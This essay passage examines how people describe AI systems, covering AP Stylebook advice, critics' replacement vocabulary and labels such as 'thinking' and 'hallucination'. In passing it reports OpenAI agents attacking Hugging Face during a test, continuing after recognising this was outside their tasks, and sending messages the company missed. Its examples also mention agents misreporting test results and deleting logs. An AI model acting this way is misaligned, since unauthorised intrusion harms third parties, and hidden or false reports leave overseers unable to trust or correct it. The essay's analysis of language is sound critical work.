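Many of Patel's critics care more about blame than prediction. They think that if people say the agents "conspired", OpenAI starts to look like a victim. The researcher Johannes Klingebiel made a similar complaint in July, before Patel's story. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports him saying that the phrase "going rogue" let the companies blame the model and avoid saying that they had messed up their experiment. Olson adds that OpenAI had admitted spotting warning signs months earlier without acting on them. The economist Christian Catalini says that to understand the accident, people should look at the race between AI companies, which discourages them from spending time on security.

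These are good reasons to blame OpenAI, but none of them depends on denying that the agents had goals. Goedecke argues that if a group of overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would still be responsible. But interns would share the blame, which is what the critics fear will happen with agents, so a dog is a better example. "The dog bit the postman because it thought he was breaking in" gives the dog a belief and a motive, but people still hold the owner responsible, especially if the dog has bitten someone before.

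Patel's story shows that the two can go together. It is full of agents that discover and conspire, but it also describes OpenAI's training as "kinda sloppy", suggests that the company had "gotten lazy" about checking for cheating, and explains how the company failed to notice the messages. In the experiments on credit and blame, treating an AI as an agent sometimes shifted responsibility from one person to another. Nobody has tested Patel's story on readers, so we don't know whether they remember the parts about OpenAI's failings as well as the part about Alexander the Great. The speaker probably matters too, because a company that says its model went rogue has an interest in leaving out its own part in what happened.

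Removing mental words can also hide things. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, rejects even "cheating" and "hacking", and says that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted the agents, which followed a logical path to an outside server. That describes the company's failure, but "hacking" is still accurate, because it means getting into somebody's computers without permission, and this happened whatever the agents were like. If weak restrictions were the whole explanation, better ones would be enough. But the logs show that the agents went on after recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, which suggests that OpenAI should also change how it trains its models.

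In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar agrees with Seth about Patel's style and would prefer something like the reports of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. Those reports are dry, but they include the pilots' mistaken beliefs. An investigator will write that a crew thought the autopilot was holding their altitude when it wasn't, and then ask why the display let them think so and who approved the display.

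## What should journalists, researchers and companies say instead?

On 23 September 2026 the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, wrote on X that "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand", and told journalists to avoid language that gives these systems human characteristics. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, AP wants journalists to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collects the angry replies to AP's post.

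### How AP's advice has changed

AP had given similar advice since 2023, when it added ten AI terms to its stylebook (Meir, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*). In an earlier version of its entries (AP Stylebook, *AI*), it said that AI systems lack thoughts and feelings, although their responses can make it seem otherwise. It also told journalists not to call an AI tool "he" or "she", and to remember that the people who build these tools have their own biases and aims. Garance Burke, the AP reporter who led the work on the AI chapter, told the Reuters Institute that coverage of AI needed more rigour.

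In May 2026, AP published an edition with a longer AI chapter. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, reports that the edition includes the term "AI agent" for a system designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution. So a journalist who follows AP may write that a system acts for somebody, but not that it wants anything.

AP itself finds the advice hard to follow. It complains in its entry on ChatGPT that outsiders can't examine the training data, which makes it harder to understand how the program "settles on its responses" and "reaches conclusions". Both phrases normally describe a person making up her mind, though neither is likely to mislead anyone.

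### Objections from three AI companies

Alan Rozenshtein, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, doubted that a stylebook should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". His objection applies to the claim in AP's post that AI systems don't think, but not to the post's instruction. In the performance sense, the claim is false of models that solve olympiad problems, and in the experience sense nobody knows how to check it. Editors can follow the instruction without settling the claim, just as they can keep the word "murderer" out of a story about a suspect without knowing whether he is innocent.

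AP could have written that people disagree about whether AI systems think, and that journalists should therefore describe what the systems did. The Russian news report *Можно ли говорить, что ИИ «думает» и «понимает»?* ("Can one say that AI 'thinks' and 'understands'?", 2026) interprets AP's advice in roughly this way.

Henry Shevlin of Google DeepMind pointed out that an AP film review could describe Optimus Prime, the robot hero of *Transformers*, as mourning and loving. People often use such words "without literal commitment", he wrote, and a style guide ought to distinguish using a word from believing that it literally applies. He is right about how people talk, but the example is weak because cinema audiences know that Optimus Prime is fictional. Someone who reads that a computer "understands" often can't tell whether the writer means it literally.

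Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, does mean it literally. He wrote that AIs "clearly think and understand", and that any definition of "think" must be wrong if it excludes something that can solve a Millennium Problem by itself. The Millennium Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, and Landymore notes that OpenAI's claim to have solved one is controversial. Even a correct solution would show only that an AI can think in the performance sense. Someone who reserves the word for conscious experience is using a different definition, and a mathematical proof can't show that definition to be flawed.

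All three men work for companies that benefit when people think highly of AI, which is a reason to examine their arguments carefully. But Rozenshtein's argument would be just as good if a competitor of AP had made it.

Anika Collier Navaroli defended AP in her advice column for Columbia Journalism Review in October. She describes a child in her family who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi after learning on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. She argues that nobody would say the child had "escaped containment", so it is absurd to use such terms for software. This is a good argument against melodrama but not against mental verbs, because she also writes that the child had "figured out" how to connect.

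Her main concern is that companies avoid responsibility for flaws that people designed into their "autocomplete machines" by making the machines seem human. She thinks journalists make this worse when they borrow the companies' language. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), written for the privacy group EPIC, similarly argues that such language lets large companies control the debate over regulation. Navaroli advises journalists to ask experts and recommends critics such as Emily Bender, but journalists who asked only those critics would miss the disagreement among experts.

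### Grok's apology

In January 2026, news spread that people were using Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of women and girls without their consent. An apology for an image of two young girls then appeared on Grok's X account. The post admitted "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter.

In *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, James Ball (2026) describes how a user then asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology" and it generated one. Reuters included the text in a story that it later amended, and other outlets apparently relied on that story. Newsweek reported that Grok had apologised, CNBC reported that it was fixing the lapses, and the Guardian wrote in a subheading that xAI "says it is working to improve systems". xAI had issued no such statement. When Reuters asked the company for comment, it got the stock reply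 "legacy media lies".

AP's rule against giving AI human characteristics would have ruled out Newsweek's headline, since apologising is a human act, but not The Guardian's subheading, which attributes an ordinary statement to a company. Critics of anthropomorphism often tell journalists to name the company instead of the software, but here that would have spread the false report that xAI had commented.

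Describing generated text as generated, and reporting the request that produced it, would have prevented all three mistakes. "A user asked Grok for a heartfelt apology, and it generated one" is accurate, and a reporter can't write it without first finding the request. The sentence also makes clear that the apology isn't evidence of what xAI was doing.

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, follows part of this rule by writing that models "generate" output rather than "say" things. She also searches her drafts for every "AI" to make sure she hasn't used it as a noun. Freire and colleagues give a grammatical reason for being careful with "say". In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb gives ChatGPT the role of an agent, which can encourage readers to imagine a speaker who means something by the words.

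Lawyers for the publishers Hachette and Cengage made a similar mistake when they wrote, in a complaint against Google, that Gemini had "confirmed" that its training data included N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season*. People usually know whether they have read a book, but Gemini has no list of its training texts to consult, so James Ball considers the confirmation worthless. The lawyers also mentioned quotations from the novel in Gemini's output. Long, exact quotations would be better evidence, and the lawyers could describe them without treating Gemini as a witness.

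### A vocabulary without minds

Bender and Nanna Inie want a much more thorough change. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), they argue that writers should describe what people use a system to do. Their later guide, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), suggests replacement wording under headings from a paper Inie and others published in the journal *First Monday* in February 2026.

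| Kind of wording | Examples | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and its products | "artificial intelligence", "goal", "good at" | "probabilistic automation", "success condition", "good for" |
| Emotion | "ChatGPT struggles", "I coaxed it" | None, because they say there are no emotions to describe |
| Communication | "prompt", "answer", "chatbot" | "text input", "output", "conversation simulator" |
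| Agency | "ChatGPT assisted students", "AI agent" | "the students used ChatGPT", "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" |
| Human roles | "tutor", "co-creator" | Words for a tool that make its function clear |
| Names and pronouns | "Claude" | "Anthropic's conversation simulator" |

"The students used ChatGPT" is as short as the original and better, because it doesn't assume the students benefited. "Good for" is also useful, since it prompts a writer to ask who uses the system and for what. Bender and Inie admit that some replacements are clunky, but they don't entirely mind, because an awkward phrase makes people stop and consider what the technology does.

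Other replacements lose information. "Probabilistic automation" could describe a spam filter or a model that proves theorems. "Success condition" is a poor substitute for "goal", because developers set the success condition and a system may work towards something else. A writer who mentioned only the success condition couldn't explain why the agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist.

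The advice to make people the subject also has exceptions. "OpenAI used its software to attack Hugging Face" would be false, because nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. "OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running" is accurate and identifies the company responsible.

The replacement for "AI agent" is partly a joke about its own ugly acronym, and Bender and Inie invite better suggestions. It has the same fault as a wishful mnemonic, because it includes a judgment about the system. "Unverified" would be wrong for an agent whose work somebody had checked.

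### The trouble with "hallucination"

People use "hallucination" when a model produces a plausible falsehood, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist. Bender and Inie object that hallucinating means perceiving something that isn't there, and that these systems don't perceive anything. A blog post, *Anthropomorphization Cedes Ground to Artificial Intelligence & LLM Ballyhoo* (2025), adds that "delusional" would be closer to the clinical meaning. Its author, who has cared for a relative with delusions, finds both words offensive when applied to a machine. Förster and Skop, cited in LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*, argue that companies use the metaphor to deflect responsibility for false output.

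AP allows "hallucinate" as long as journalists explain that the technology produces false, inaccurate or illogical information. It notes that some people in the field prefer "confabulation" or simpler terms, to avoid a comparison with mental illness. But doctors use "confabulation" for the false memories that some patients with brain damage report, so that word also invites a medical comparison. In August 2026 somebody asked AP to ban "hallucinate" as an "inaccurate, industry-friendly term". PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that AP didn't seem ready to change its position but might reconsider.

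Bender and Inie's replacement, "undesirable output", is too broad, because it also covers insults and correct instructions for making a bomb. They argue that the system produces all its output in the same way, so only readers can tell good output from bad. That is true of the final step, in which the program picks a token, but Jack Lindsey and colleagues found a relevant difference earlier in Claude 3.5 Haiku's calculation. The model declined to answer by default, but features that responded to familiar names suppressed that refusal. When they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name was familiar, the model named one he hadn't written.

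Writers usually don't need a special term. "The chatbot cited three court cases that don't exist" is more informative than "the chatbot hallucinated", and it doesn't imply perception or illness.

### Advice for researchers

Researchers sometimes need mental words because they are studying the abilities those words name. In a 2019 article for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, "Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care", Shevlin and Marta Halina asked researchers to use such terms carefully and consistently when comparing artificial and biological intelligence. One of their examples was "theory of mind", which psychologists use for the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. Shevlin's criticism of AP is consistent with this advice, because researchers can use a term carefully by saying what it means and how they tested for it.

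"Role play with large language models" (2023), by Murray Shanahan and two co-authors, suggests another approach, which is to describe a chatbot as playing a character. People can then use ordinary mental words for the character without applying them to the model. This description fits Grok's apology well, since Grok played a contrite spokesman at a user's request. It also distinguishes two kinds of false answer. A model may play an honest character but have out-of-date information, or it may play a liar. New information might correct the first kind but probably not the second.

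"Playing a character" is itself a metaphor from human life, since an actor normally knows that he is acting. It also works better for conversation than for action, because an agent that deletes somebody's files while playing a hacker has still deleted them. Shanahan and his co-authors warn that an agent only role-playing an instinct for self-preservation could still do real harm.

### "Thinking" and "reasoning" as product labels

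AI companies sell "thinking" and "reasoning" as features that customers can adjust. Anthropic introduced "extended thinking" in 2025, Google gave some Gemini models a "thinking budget", and OpenAI let developers choose a level of "reasoning effort". In the companies' developer documentation, the words mostly refer to an amount of text. OpenAI explained that its models produce "reasoning tokens" before the visible answer and that customers pay for them as output. Anthropic let developers set a maximum number of thinking tokens. Output from Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $15 per million tokens, so 16,000 tokens of "thinking" cost 24 cents.

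When Anthropic introduced extended thinking, it also warned that it didn't know for certain whether the displayed text represented what was happening inside the model, and that models often based decisions on factors the text didn't mention. Someone who sees only the heading "thinking" in an app doesn't get that warning.

"Reasoning model" is acceptable as a technical term because a researcher can define it, but a button in an app has no room for a definition. A company could replace "Thought for 40 seconds" with "Answered after 40 seconds" without losing anything the customer needs. It could also put the text the model generated before answering under the heading "Working", with a note that this text may not show how the model reached its answer.

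### Five sentences rewritten

The table gives literal replacements for five common kinds of sentence. The details are invented, and the numbers in brackets are word counts.

| Original | Literal replacement | Accuracy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model decided to refuse the loan." (7) | "The bank refused the loan because its software scored her below the cut-off." (13) | Better, since it gives the reason and names the bank | Better, because the applicant knows that a higher score could change the result |
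| "It knows French contract law." (5) | "It answered 46 of 50 questions on French contract law correctly." (11) | Better, since it gives the evidence and the number of errors | Narrower, because it gives no indication of whether the system can draft a contract |
| "It tried to delete the log." (6) | "It sent three different commands to delete the log, and all failed." (12) | More detailed, with less suggestion of an aim | Worse, because readers have less reason to expect a fourth attempt |
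| "It understood my question." (4) | "It gave a relevant answer." (5) | Safer, since the user could see that the answer was relevant | Narrower, because a relevant answer might depend on the exact wording of the question |
| "The agent lied about the tests." (6) | "The agent reported that all tests had passed, but two had failed." (12) | Better, unless there is evidence of deception | Worse if the agent hides failures to get a better score |

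The replacements take 53 words, compared with 28 for the originals. Headlines don't always have room for that, but the extra words about the loan are worth including, partly because the writer has to find out about the cut-off before mentioning it. "Decided" could be reasonable in a different case. If an engineer lets an agent choose between two ways of storing data, and it compares them and picks the second, "the agent decided to use the second" describes what happened and doesn't hide anybody's responsibility.

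"Tried" is the hardest of these words to replace. It implies that the system was working towards a result and would change its method if one failed, which a security engineer needs to know. She can test this prediction by blocking the commands the agent has used and seeing whether it finds another. "It tried to delete the log, sending three different commands" gives both the prediction and the evidence, and is two words shorter than the literal version.

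"Lied" requires more evidence, because an agent that misread the test results would produce the same false report. If the agent's working text included a plan to conceal the failures, the writer should describe that plan. Without such evidence, "reported" is the better verb.

Getting the particular story right is a better reason to make these changes than trying to alter what readers think of AI in general. Hou and colleagues found little sign that ordinary wording has that broader effect.

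### Replacements that are vague or misleading

"Processes" sounds neutral mainly because it is vague. "The system processed her application" is true whether the system approved the application, rejected it or sent it to the wrong department. The Russian report suggests replacing "the system understands the task" with a phrase meaning "correctly interprets the request". But interpreting a request correctly is very close to understanding it, so the new phrase raises the same question.

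Bryson prefers to say that people train models, not that models learn. This wording usefully draws attention to the developers, but it doesn't remove the comparison with living things. People also train dogs and apprentices, and saying that someone has trained a dog implies that the dog has learned something.

"Predicts" is accurate for a base model, whose probabilities estimate which token comes next in a piece of human writing. It is less accurate for an assistant that developers have also trained with rewards, because its probabilities partly reflect which answers earned rewards, even if a person wouldn't have written them. The word can also confuse readers, who usually take a prediction to be a forecast. In a story about a bank, a scoring program may predict that a customer won't repay a loan, while a language model "predicts" each word of the letter telling her so, though only the scoring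 program makes a forecast about her.

"Generates" describes a model's text well but its actions poorly. If an agent deletes a company's customer records, "The agent deleted the records" is clearer than "The agent generated text that resulted in the removal of the records." The longer sentence is literally true, because the agent generates a command that other software carries out, but it makes the loss sound like a problem with the writing. People already say that software deletes things without assuming it has a mind.
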